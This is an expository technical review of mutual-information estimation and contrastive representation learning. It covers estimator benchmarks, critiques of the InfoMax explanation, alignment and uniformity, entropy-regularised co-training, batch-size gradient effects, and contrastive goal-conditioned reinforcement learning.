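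### Low-dimensional structure

McAllester and Stratos's theorem does not cover plug-in estimates, which come with no guarantee, but the resampling argument is still relevant to them. An estimator that correctly returns 100 nats from 10,000 real pairs would usually return about 100 for the decoy list too, although the decoy's mutual information is at most 21.3 nats. Trusting the estimate therefore means assuming that the true distribution does not resemble the decoy and that the ratio learned from the observed pairs extends to unseen ones.

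*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* describes one condition that makes this assumption reasonable. Two variables may have thousands of coordinates but depend on each other through only a few hidden ones. A critic that compresses x and y into short vectors then has to learn only the dependence between the hidden coordinates.

In the experiments, fixed random networks generated X and Y, with 500 coordinates each, from a set of hidden variables. The true mutual information was always 4 bits. With 10 hidden variables, each carried 0.4 bits, and the InfoNCE estimates approached the true value with fewer samples than coordinates. With 100 hidden variables, each carried only 0.04 bits, and estimates from 100,000 samples captured only part of the information. With 500 hidden variables, the method failed at every sample size tried. For linear Gaussian models, the paper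 derives a rule that the number of samples must be at least about m²/I for m hidden variables. For m = 100 and I = 4, this is 2,500, far fewer than an accurate estimate needed in the experiment. The rule is better read as the number of samples at which any dependence becomes detectable.

*DEMI* (2020), a different method from Sordoni and colleagues' DEMI, includes a harder test on 32,000 samples of cubed Gaussian data, in which all 100 coordinates matter. When the true mutual information was 40 nats, three versions of SMILE were off by 15 to 18 nats and InfoNCE by 33.

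*Accurate Estimation* also proposes a set of checks for a fixed dataset:

1. **Stop at the right time.** After each pass through the data, compute the estimate on held-out pairs. Choose the pass at which this value peaks, and report the estimate on the training pairs at that point.
2. **Find the right critic size.** Lengthen the vectors that the critic uses for x and y until the estimate stops rising.
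3. **Vary the sample size.** Divide the data into 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, extrapolate the line to infinite data. If it does not, report that the estimate failed.
4. **Report an interval**, based on how much the estimates vary between parts of the same size.

The tests of this procedure used InfoNCE and SMILE, not plug-in estimates, although steps 2 to 4 do not depend on a bound. In the case with 10 hidden variables, the procedure came close to 4 bits from only 256 samples. For pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their class, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of about 3.3. By contrast, newer methods such as f-DIME and the diffusion-based MINDE failed or were unreliable when there were no more samples than coordinates.

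The first step uses a value from training data, so even InfoNCE loses its guarantee. The third step can reveal that an estimate depends on sample size, but a straight line does not prove the estimate is right. The decoy list would produce the same line, because every part of its sample looks like real data too. The researchers make a similar point about training, where a critic that is far from the best one can give a wrong estimate even when the line is straight.

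### What the benchmarks show

Lee and Rhee compared seven estimators on their three kinds of data. The table gives the mean squared error in squared bits, so a value of 1 means an estimate is typically off by about 1 bit.

| Method | Gaussian, 6 bits | Images, 6 bits | Text, 6 bits | Gaussian, 10 bits | Images, 10 bits | Text, 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.09 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 18.40 | 16.74 | 17.76 |
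| DV | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 | about 10⁷ | 9.53 | 2.35 |
| NWJ | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.89 | 1.58 | 2.66 |
| MINE | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.97 | 3.25 | 2.03 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 4.20 | 0.32 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 8.99 | 0.75 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 4.90 | 2.48 |

When the true mutual information was 6 bits, SMILE with τ = 5 was best or nearly best on Gaussian data, images and text. At 10 bits, the best method was different for each, and the same SMILE setting was among the worst on images. Good results on Gaussian data are therefore weak evidence about which estimator to use for images or text. InfoNCE's errors at 10 bits are about as large as they would be if its estimates were capped at 6 bits.

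Lee and Rhee also found that enlarging the images to 10,000 pixels made almost no difference when the shared information was 1 bit, which fits the idea that hidden dimensions matter more than visible ones. Deeper critics were no more accurate. Placing the digits on unrelated background pictures made the estimates less accurate, especially when the background was strong.

They also estimated the information shared by two images at successive layers of a trained network. By the data-processing inequality, later layers cannot contain more of this information than earlier ones, but the estimates were higher for later layers. The estimators missed information in the early layers because it was in a form that the critic could not easily use.

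Foresti and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. On raw digit images with a true value of 2.3 nats, NWJ was off by 1.36 nats and MINE by 0.40. On colour photographs from CIFAR-10, these critic-based methods failed completely. When a trained network first reduced each photograph to 512 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were all within 0.05 nats of the true value. A simple nearest-neighbour method was within 0.01 nats when the network's output had 16 numbers. Compression can only remove information, so these estimates describe the compressed data and may miss some of the information in the original photographs.

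The diffusion-based estimators tracked large values best in high dimensions, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. Nearest-neighbour methods did best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. For some distributions, the obstacle is numerical precision. If X and Y are scalar Gaussians with a correlation of 0.999999, their mutual information is only 6.56 nats, but an error of one millionth in the correlation, roughly the rounding error of single-precision numbers, can change the answer completely.

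These results support choosing an estimator by testing several on artificial data that resemble the real data in dimension, sample size and type, and whose mutual information is known and close to the value expected for the real data. Neither Lee and Rhee nor Foresti and colleagues tested a plug-in classifier, so the favourable results for InfoNCE-anchor come only from the researchers who proposed it.

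## Whether mutual information explains what contrastive training learns

Most people who train with a contrastive loss never use the mutual-information estimate. They want the encoder, and they judge it by how well a simple classifier performs on its features. A common explanation for the encoder's success is that contrastive training maximises mutual information. If so, tighter bounds should produce better features.

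### The InfoMax explanation

The explanation comes from the paper that introduced InfoNCE, in which van den Oord and colleagues aimed to encode the past and future of a signal in a way that preserved as much of their mutual information as possible. They argued that this would extract the hidden variables the two share. Minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on that mutual information, so training seemed to serve this aim directly.

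Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, introduced Deep InfoMax, which trains an image encoder to maximise the estimated mutual information between the image and its code. They found that maximising this estimate for the whole image was often insufficient for classification, and that averaging it over small patches worked much better. An encoder with limited capacity can increase its mutual information with the whole image by recording noise from one patch, but that noise carries no information about the other patches.

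Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter (2019), in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views*, applied the idea to two copies of each image with randomly altered crops and colours. A linear classifier on their features reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet, more than 12 points above earlier results. They argued that information shared across such copies has to concern high-level factors, such as which objects are present. They also used a more powerful network and acknowledged that gains in this field may come largely from better architectures.

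Papers still use the mutual-information explanation. *C²MOE* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, calls maximising mutual information a key factor in the success of contrastive learning. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) includes a lemma on the equivalence of minimising InfoNCE and maximising mutual information.

### Encoders that cannot change the mutual information

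Tschannen and colleagues tested the explanation on MNIST digits. They cut each image into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder for each half to maximise the InfoNCE or the NWJ bound on the mutual information between the two codes. The critic was bilinear, g₁(x)ᵀW g₂(y), where g₁ and g₂ are the encoders and W is a learned matrix. They then froze the top-half encoder and trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from its code. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate, while small networks trained on labels reach about 94%.

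In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible networks, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training. The estimate of it and the classifier's accuracy both rose, so an increase in mutual information cannot explain the better features.

The encoders and the matrix W together form one critic for the original image halves. As training improved this critic, the bound moved closer to the true mutual information, which did not change. This required the encoders to put the shared information into a form that a bilinear function can use, which probably also made it easier for a linear classifier to use.

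Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder to make the digits hard to recognise. A linear classifier learned to identify the digit from the code, while the encoder learned to push the classifier's output towards equal probabilities for all ten digits. The encoder initially copied the pixels almost exactly. After training, a linear classifier identified digits significantly less accurately from the code than from the pixels, although the code still contained all the information in the image.

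The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues include a milder example. Replacing the linear classifier with one that had a single hidden layer raised phone accuracy from 64.6% to 72.5% on the same representation, so the representation contained phone information that the linear classifier could not use.

In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that could either keep or lose information. The encoders initially copied their input almost exactly, which is already optimal for mutual information. Both halves of each image had the same random noise added, so the noise was part of the information they shared. During training, the bound and the accuracy rose while the encoders became steadily harder to invert and appeared to suppress much of the noise. An encoder that is hard to invert may still be invertible in exact arithmetic, so these results suggest the direction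 in which training moves but don't measure a loss of information.

### Tighter bounds and worse features

Tschannen and colleagues next compared three critics on identical encoders: the bilinear critic; a separable critic, which passed each code through its own small network and took the inner product of the results; and a single network that took both codes as input. The last two had about 40,000 parameters each.

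With the NWJ bound, the single network gave the highest value and the bilinear critic the lowest. Feature accuracy was in the opposite order, with the bilinear critic best and the single network barely better than raw pixels. Accuracy followed a similar pattern with InfoNCE, but all three critics came close to its ceiling of ln 128 = 4.85 nats, so the InfoNCE values are of little use for comparing tightness. More flexible critics likely gave worse features because they can do the matching themselves, which leaves the encoder with little need to organise its code.

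The choice of encoder also affected feature quality. Tschannen and colleagues trained a fully connected encoder with 238,000 parameters and a convolutional one with 220,000, each to a target bound of 2 or 4 nats instead of maximising the bound. At both targets, the convolutional encoder gave clearly better features, although both designs reach about 94% accuracy when trained on labels. The bound, which is all a practitioner can observe, therefore did not predict feature quality. The encoders' true mutual information may still have differed, because the bound can fall short of it by different amounts.

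The critic and encoder experiments gave similar results on CIFAR-10 photographs. The datasets were small and the networks simple, so the experiments cannot show how much each factor contributes in large models. They do show that minimising InfoNCE is not strictly equivalent to maximising mutual information, because the loss of the invertible encoders fell while the mutual information stayed constant. On whether maximising mutual information is a good objective, Tschannen and colleagues write, "Possibly, but it is clearly not sufficient." They suggest developing measures that count only the information that a model of limited power can extract.

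### Better estimates without better features

InfoNCE-anchor, which adds a class for candidate sets without a positive, estimates mutual information much more accurately than InfoNCE. Ryu and colleagues tested whether it also produces better features. They trained a ResNet-18 convolutional network without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a batch size of 256 and the same optimiser for every loss. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the resulting features. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five the classifier rates most probable.

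| Loss | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98% | 89.69% |
| InfoNCE-anchor | 65.74% | 89.24% |
| Chi-squared | 65.59% | 88.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon (binary classifier) | 61.69% | 87.33% |
| Spherical score | 4.33% | 17.91% |

The first three losses are within 0.4 points of each other, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs, so they are best treated as equal. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary factor c(y) in InfoNCE is either nearly constant in practice or irrelevant to the features. Comparing InfoNCE with InfoNCE-anchor is a weak test by itself, because the anchor term has a weight of only 1/256 at this batch size, which makes the two losses almost the same.

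The Jensen–Shannon result is stronger evidence. This loss also recovers the full density ratio in theory, yet its features were more than four points worse than InfoNCE's. Ryu and colleagues attribute the gap to the benefit of many candidates. Hjelm and colleagues had also found that InfoNCE often gave better features than the Jensen–Shannon loss, but that the Jensen–Shannon loss did better with few negatives. The number of candidates cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the chi-squared loss, in the form that Ryu and colleagues list, scores pairs one at a time like the Jensen–Shannon loss, and it matched InfoNCE. Ryu and colleagues attribute the collapse of the spherical score to poor optimisation.

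*DEMI* reports a more favourable result for a new estimator, which it compared with MINE, SMILE, InfoNCE and the Jensen–Shannon loss inside Deep InfoMax. Features learned with the new estimator gave classification performance close to, or better than, that of a fully supervised network. But changing the estimator also changes the encoder's gradients, so a good result does not show that accurate estimation caused it.

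Livne (2025), in *Contrastive Mutual Information Learning*, started from a model that maximises the information between inputs and codes and encourages the codes to cluster. It underperformed on tasks such as classification. Livne then added a contrastive term and reports better results than either the original model or InfoNCE on classification and regression, with images and molecules.

### Alignment and uniformity

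Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, propose an explanation that does not rely on mutual information. Many encoders scale every code f(x) to length 1, so all codes lie on a sphere. The critic is then the inner product f(x)·f(y) divided by a constant τ, the temperature. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives M grows, the contrastive loss minus ln M approaches

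−(1/τ) · average of f(x)·f(y) over true pairs + average over x of ln [ average over x′ of exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ]

where x′ is drawn independently of x. The first term is lowest when both members of every true pair have the same code, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second is lowest when the codes are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect uniformity, if the encoder can achieve it.

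With its sign reversed, this limit is the unnormalised Barber–Agakov bound with f(x)·f(y)/τ as the critic. Wang and Isola therefore study the same quantity as the InfoMax explanation but interpret it differently. Mutual information is entropy minus conditional entropy. Uniformity favours a high entropy, but alignment requires more than a low conditional entropy. If the two codes of every pair were exact opposites, each would determine the other, so their mutual information would be as high as if they were identical, but their alignment would be as poor as possible.

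To test this account, Wang and Isola trained more than 500 encoders with various combinations of losses. They measured alignment by the average distance between the codes of true pairs, and uniformity by the logarithm of the average of exp(−t · squared distance) over independent pairs, where t is a positive constant. Encoders that did well on both measures gave the best results on later tasks. Wang and Isola also continued training a poorly trained encoder on the measures themselves. Optimising only one reduced accuracy, while optimising both steadily improved it.

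They then trained encoders on the two measures alone, without a contrastive loss. The table compares the best encoder of each kind.

| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

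The two measures did slightly better than the contrastive loss on images but about three to four points worse on text. They seem to capture most of what matters for images but less of what matters for text.

When contrastive training uses no altered copies of images, neither its loss nor mutual information determines which images end up close together. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* proves that, in that case, swapping the codes of any two images, say a dog and a truck, leaves the loss unchanged. The swap also leaves mutual information unchanged because it is reversible. Random cropping ties the codes of different images together, because crops of two different images can look the same. In the paper's experiments, cropping accounted for most of the benefit of altering images. Flipping and conversion to greyscale, which do not make different images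 look the same, were no better than leaving the images unaltered.

*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) gives a motivating example in which the codes that InfoNCE learned lay on a two-dimensional surface. Codes on a one-dimensional curve could also have had infinite mutual information, because any continuous variable has infinite mutual information with an exact copy of itself. Maximising mutual information therefore does not explain why training produced a surface. The paper argues that alignment and uniformity do not fully explain it either.

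### Factorising the log density ratio, and metric learning

Ryu and colleagues describe contrastive training as a way to factorise the log density ratio. This ratio can be pictured as a table with a row for every x, a column for every y, and ln r(x,y) in each cell. Mutual information reduces the table to one number, the average of the cells weighted by how often each pair occurs. An inner-product critic approximates every cell by the inner product of a vector for x and a vector for y. If two values of x, such as two images, have the same ratio with every y, they need the same vector, provided that the y vectors point in enough different directions.

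This account fits the finding that simple critics give good features, and it may explain why c(y) seems not to matter. This factor adds a constant to each column, which leaves the differences between rows unchanged. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg described word2vec as a matrix factorisation in 2014. The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with the account but do not test it directly.

Tschannen and colleagues point instead to metric learning, which trains an encoder to place an item closer to a matching item than to others. If both views share one encoder φ and the critic is φ(x)·φ(y), the InfoNCE loss is

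average of ln [ 1 + Σ exp( φ(x)·φ(y′) − φ(x)·φ(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives y′. Kihyuk Sohn had proposed this loss for metric learning in 2016. An inner product is a poor critic for estimating mutual information. With codes of length 1 and a temperature of 0.5, for example, all scores lie between −2 and 2, so the bound cannot exceed 4 nats at any batch size. But it is a natural choice for arranging points in space, because it directly measures how close two codes are.

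Metric-learning researchers also consider the choice of negatives crucial, whereas the mutual-information bound requires negatives to be drawn independently from p(x). Tschannen and colleagues showed that InfoNCE and NWJ can both overestimate mutual information when the draws are not independent. They generated pairs of numbers with an overall correlation of 0.2, so the true mutual information was 0.02 nats. All pairs in a batch shared a random offset, and the correlation within a batch was 0.9, which corresponds to 0.83 nats.

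Some methods nevertheless benefit from negatives that are not independent draws, as van den Oord and colleagues' speech model did from same-speaker negatives. In *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, choosing negatives with high critic scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 43.2% to 45.3%, even though it makes the bound looser.

### What the mutual-information account still explains

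Hjelm and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wanted to maximise mutual information and did not need its precise value, so they were willing to replace it with a more stable measure of dependence. A bound can be far too low and still indicate which of two encoders preserves more information, but this defence requires that some change to the encoder would increase the true mutual information. No change can do this for invertible encoders, yet training still improved their features.

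Mutual information has also been useful for comparing and simplifying methods. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* shows that several image-learning algorithms, originally justified in different ways, all maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between altered copies of an image. Replacing one algorithm's improvised approximations with plain InfoNCE raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.3% to 81.2%. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) extends this approach to losses that contrast individual coordinates of the codes instead of whole images, and derives a bound that allows for the dependence between coordinates.

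The best argument for the mutual-information account is that the choice of views determines which information the encoder's codes can share. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) points out that choosing how to crop and alter images fixes the mutual information between an image and its altered copy. By the data-processing inequality, the encoder can only preserve this information or lose some of it.

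*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) argues that good views share all the information the later task needs and as little else as possible. Tian and colleagues call this the InfoMin principle. The encoder misses useful information if the views share too little and also learns irrelevant detail if they share too much.

Tian and colleagues took pairs of patches from the same photograph and increased the distance between them from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. The InfoNCE estimate of mutual information fell steadily, while accuracy on two sets of photographs rose until the distance reached 128 pixels and then fell. Bachman and colleagues had also found that their model did worse when the two image regions it compared overlapped too much. Tian and colleagues then combined several strong alterations to reduce the information shared by the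 views. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, an earlier contrastive method with the same type of network.

The distance experiment used InfoNCE only to compare views while the network stayed the same, so it did not need an accurate estimate. The proof that InfoMin views are optimal assumes that the encoder keeps all the information the views share and discards the rest. An invertible encoder violates this assumption because it discards nothing. Even when the assumption holds, it specifies only which information the code contains, so a linear classifier may still be unable to use that information.

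## Choosing a training objective in light of the limits

An encoder can be trained without measuring mutual information, because training requires only a direction in which to change the encoder's parameters. Someone choosing a loss can therefore often avoid the limits on estimating mutual information. How easy this is depends on whether the model predicts fixed data or a target that it also learns.

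### When the target is fixed data

Let X be data that training cannot change, such as the next word of a text, and let h be a network's summary of the context. The Barber–Agakov lower bound on I(X;h) is H(X) minus the cross-entropy of q(x|h). H(X) is constant here, so reducing the cross-entropy by one nat raises the bound by one nat. For example, if words have an entropy of 7 nats out of context, a loss of 5 nats implies a mutual information of at least 2 nats, and a loss of 4 implies at least 3. If the entropy is not 7 nats, both values are wrong, but the improvement is still 1 nat and the gradient is the same. The loss is an ordinary average over examples, so a batch gives an unbiased gradient without any negatives.

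Next-token prediction, the training objective of language models, fits this description. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so its denominator is computed exactly rather than estimated from sampled candidates. Classification with human labels is the same case with fewer possible answers. As with contrastive bounds, some of the improvement may come from making the summary easier to use rather than more informative.

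The drawback is that q(x|h) has to be a full generative model of X. This is practical for text, but for images and sound it takes a lot of computation, which led van den Oord and colleagues to use a contrastive loss instead. Random noise adds the same amount to every model's best possible loss, so it does not change which model is optimal, but predictable, unimportant detail, such as the texture of a lawn, uses up the network's capacity. Predicting a shorter description of the data can avoid this, but then the model has to learn the description too.

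### When the model learns its own target

In this case, cross-entropy alone is a bad objective. If a network chooses what another network has to predict, the easiest choice is a constant, which is perfectly predictable and carries no information. McAllester (2018), in *Information Theoretic Co-Training*, prevents this by adding an entropy term. Let x be a stretch of the past and y a stretch of the future:

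1. A confirmation model reads y and outputs a symbol z from a small alphabet. A predictor reads x and assigns a probability to each symbol.
2. Since z depends on x only through y, the data-processing inequality gives I(x;y) ≥ I(x;z).
3. I(x;z) equals H(z) − H(z|x).
4. H(z|x) is hard to compute, because it involves every future that could follow a given past. The predictor's cross-entropy can replace it, since it is never lower.

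Hence

I(x;y) ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy of the predictor

and training adjusts both models to raise the right-hand side. The weather example, with the forecast as x and the weather as y, shows why both terms are necessary. The table assumes the best possible predictor.

| Symbol z | H(z) (nats) | Cross-entropy (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The weather | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
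| A random coin flip | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Maximising entropy minus cross-entropy favours the weather, whereas minimising cross-entropy alone selects the constant symbol and maximising entropy alone does not distinguish the weather from a coin flip.

One equation in McAllester's derivation mistakenly gives the predictor's excess cross-entropy as a divergence from the confirmation model's probabilities given y, when it should use the probabilities of z given x. The mistake doesn't affect the bound, and a later paper by Stratos has the correct version.

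If z is y itself, H(z) is constant and the objective reduces to the fixed-target case. McAllester expects this choice to give a poor estimate of mutual information, because raw sense data are hard to model and the estimate would be a small difference between two large cross-entropies.

### Why the code should have few symbols

The entropy term can be estimated despite McAllester and Stratos's theorem, which limits guaranteed lower bounds on entropy to 2 ln N + 5 nats for N samples. That limit matters only for large entropies, and a code with 64 symbols has an entropy of at most ln 64 = 4.16 nats, or 6 bits. With so few symbols, each one occurs often enough for simple counting to work. McAllester and Stratos mention a small number of possible values as an assumption that makes accurate estimates possible.

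A small alphabet also limits how much information the code can carry. With 64 symbols, the bound can never exceed 6 bits, the same ceiling as InfoNCE with 64 candidates. McAllester therefore also considers strings of symbols. Twenty symbols from an alphabet of 64 could carry up to 120 bits, but their entropy is too large to estimate by counting, so a third model must estimate it by cross-entropy. The objective is then a difference of two cross-entropies and no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In principle, the confirmation model could inflate this difference by expanding a little shared information into a long string that looks random to the third model, as in the earlier ciphertext example. McAllester recommends limiting the size of the alphabet and the length of the string to make the difference more numerically stable.

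McAllester tested the single-symbol version on 1.1 million short frames of recorded speech. The past and the future were 15 frames each, with a gap of 5 frames between them. Even with the entropy term, 43 of the 64 symbols fell out of use in the first few passes through the data, leaving 21. McAllester replaced 21 of the unused symbols with noisy copies of the surviving ones and continued training. On held-out speech, the most probable symbol given the past then matched the most probable symbol given the future 78.6% of the time.

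To compare the symbols with speech sounds, McAllester labelled each symbol with the sound it most often accompanied. These labels were correct for 35.1% of frames, compared with about 80% for the best supervised methods and 13% for always answering "silence". McAllester described the experiment as very preliminary.

### Part-of-speech induction

*Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction* (Stratos, 2018) applies the same objective to a task that suits a small code, sorting words into grammatical categories without labelled examples. Here y is a word, x is the two words on each side of it, and z is one of 45 labels, the number of categories in a standard corpus of newspaper text. In "had these keys in my", either the word "keys" or its neighbours are enough to identify a plural noun, so a label on which both classifiers agree is likely to reflect a grammatical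 category.

The entropy term complicates training on batches because it depends on each label's frequency in the whole corpus. Stratos showed that the resulting gradient error depends on the logarithm of the ratio of each label's share of the corpus to its share of the batch. If a label is twice as common in the corpus as in the batch, this logarithm is only 0.69. In practice, batches of 80 words were enough for training.

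The batch entropy also underestimates the true entropy on average, so the objective remains a lower bound on average. With 45 equally common labels and a batch of 80 words, the shortfall is about 0.3 nats by a standard approximation. With a million labels, the entropy of a batch that size could not exceed ln 80 = 4.38 nats, even if the true entropy were 13.8 nats.

Stratos's method labelled 78.1% of words correctly, after matching each induced label to its most frequent true category. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 74.9%, and Brown clustering, a classic method that also maximises mutual information, reached 65.6%. Stratos tuned the settings on this corpus, but the same settings averaged 71.4% on ten other datasets, each in a different language, against 66.7% for the best earlier method. The design of the classifiers mattered as much as the objective. Without the part of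 the network that reads a word's spelling, accuracy fell from 80.1% in the best run to 65.6%.

A second objective, a generalisation of Brown clustering, reached only 48.8%, which Stratos attributes to a much greater sensitivity to noise in small batches. The formula in the paper does not support this explanation. Its logarithm splits into one term for each classifier, so the objective does not reward the two for agreeing. The objective's gradient error for the word classifier is also identical to that of the successful one.

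### Entropy terms in image models

Several methods for learning image features without labels also predict a learned target. *The Role of Entropy and Reconstruction in Multi-View Self-Supervised Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Blaas and colleagues, 2023) analyses them with the same kind of bound. DeepCluster and SwAV sort the codes of images into clusters and train the network to predict the cluster of one view of an image from another view. Both keep the clusters about equally common, which holds the entropy of the cluster assignments near its maximum, so Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that both methods maximise a lower bound on mutual information.

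BYOL and DINO use a second network, the teacher, to produce the target. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the weights of the network being trained. Neither method maximises entropy directly. DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, and without this step its entropy and accuracy became extremely low. When Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replaced DINO's loss with one that included an entropy term, it could train without the subtraction.

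They made the same replacement in BYOL and in SimCLR, a contrastive method. With the original batch size of 4,096, ImageNet accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original methods' accuracy. With a batch size of 512, the original BYOL lost more than 20 points, while the version with the entropy term lost less than 3. With large batches, the original BYOL reached high accuracy even though its entropy fell slightly, so a stable entropy can be enough.

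A learned code can later serve as a fixed prediction target. McAllester's lecture describes two speech systems from Facebook that work this way. The first, wav2vec 2.0 (2020), learned to turn sound into a sequence of discrete units from 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings. The second, an ordinary generative model trained on those units, could continue a spoken prompt much as a language model continues text. This second stage is next-token prediction, but the model doesn't have to account for every detail of the sound.

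### What a small K does to the gradient

Contrastive losses prevent collapse without estimating an entropy. A constant code gives all K candidates the same score, so the loss is ln K, as for a random guess. Their problem is that choosing the positive can become too easy. The gradient of InfoNCE with respect to the positive's score has the size

1 − q(positive)

where q(positive) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. The gradients for the negatives add up to the same amount. Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, point out that this number multiplies every gradient, so even an informative negative has little effect if the classifier is already confident. Suppose that the critic's exponentiated score is 1,000 for the positive and 1 for each negative:

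| K | Probability of the positive | Gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 1,024 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| 16,384 | 0.058 | 0.942 |

*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (Chen, Gan et al., 2021) describes the same effect in terms of the bound. When the InfoNCE estimate approaches ln K, the positive takes almost all the softmax weight and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic then corrupt the small gradient that remains.

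Both groups removed the positive from the denominator of the softmax. Their losses look different but have the same gradients, and the multiplier becomes 1. Yeh and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with and without this change and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features.

| Batch size | InfoNCE | Positive removed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56.8% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 63.4% |
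| 128 | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| 256 | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| 512 | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 66.1% |

The advantage shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.0 as the batch grows, as one would expect if the multiplier was the problem.

However, the modified loss no longer has the density ratio as its solution. In the 1,024-symbol copying example with 64 candidates, none of the negatives matches in 94% of cases. In those cases, raising the score for a match always lowers the loss, so the best score is infinite, although the true ratio is 1,024. Image models avoid infinite scores because their codes have length 1. With the temperature of 0.1 that Yeh and colleagues used on ImageNet, every score lies between −10 and 10. The modified loss is therefore a reasonable choice for learning features but not for estimating mutual information.

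### Larger batches and harder negatives

Larger batches raise the multiplier but spread the gradient over more negatives. *Concrete Jungle* (2026), a paper on models that match images with text, measured the gradient from a hard negative, one that is easy to confuse with the positive, relative to the gradient from the positive. This ratio was above 32% with a batch of 256 and below 20% with a batch of 1,024. However, going back to the smaller batch reduced general performance by 2.16% and performance on compositional tasks by 1.18%, both in relative terms. The paper recommends adding a margin to the loss instead.

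Small batches also leave the codes less evenly spread. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on the variance of the similarity between unrelated items when training splits n items into batches of m. The variance is zero when all n items are in one batch. For n = 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.009 with batches of 100 and 0.11 with batches of 10.

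Another option is to choose harder negatives. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Refinement via Contrastive Learning and Consistent Semantic-Structural Constraints* (2023) draws negatives with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · similarity of x and y)

where a larger β makes similar candidates more common. This changes what a standard InfoNCE critic learns, because the distribution of the negatives is the denominator of its ratio. The best critic is then ln r(x,y) − β · similarity, plus a term that depends only on y. Someone who needs the original ratio can add β · similarity back to the score, but ln K minus the loss is no longer a lower bound on mutual information.

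Relatedly, Chen and colleagues show that lowering the temperature gives the hardest negatives in the batch a larger share of the gradient.

### The ceiling limits the loss value, not the critic

The ln K ceiling applies only to the mutual-information estimate computed from the loss. The best critic does not depend on K, so a critic trained with only two candidates can in principle learn a ratio of a million. In practice, the training signal is weak with few candidates. Suppose one candidate has a ratio of 1,000, all the others have a ratio of 1, and the critic overestimates the large ratio tenfold. The error raises the expected loss by 0.0014 nats with 2 candidates and by 0.08 nats with 64. With two candidates, the high-ratio candidate is the negative in only about one such set in a thousand, and only those sets push the critic to correct its overestimate.

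McAllester's 2022 lecture lists the ceiling as a weakness of contrastive learning, along with the risk that picking out the true pair "may be too easy". CLIP's batches of 2¹⁵ pairs can guarantee at most 15 bits of mutual information, while McAllester considers 100 bits plausible for a sentence and its translation. He suggests turning x into a discrete code, for example by clustering, and estimating the code's entropy and conditional entropy with separate cross-entropy models. The ceiling does not matter to someone who only needs the density ratio.

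### Reaching goals with a density ratio

One such use is goal-reaching in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on a state s, an action a and a later state g. For a true pair, g comes from the same recorded run as s and a. For an independent pair, it comes from a random one. With the binary loss, the best critic satisfies

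exp f(s,a,g) = p(g | s,a) / p(g)

where p(g|s,a) is the probability of being at g at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this probability is the agent's expected discounted reward if the reward is the chance of reaching g at the next step. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest score. Suppose that one action leads to the goal with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.005, and that p(g) is 0.001. The ratios are 20 and 5. If the goal were ten times rarer overall, they would be 200 and 50, and the choice would be the same.

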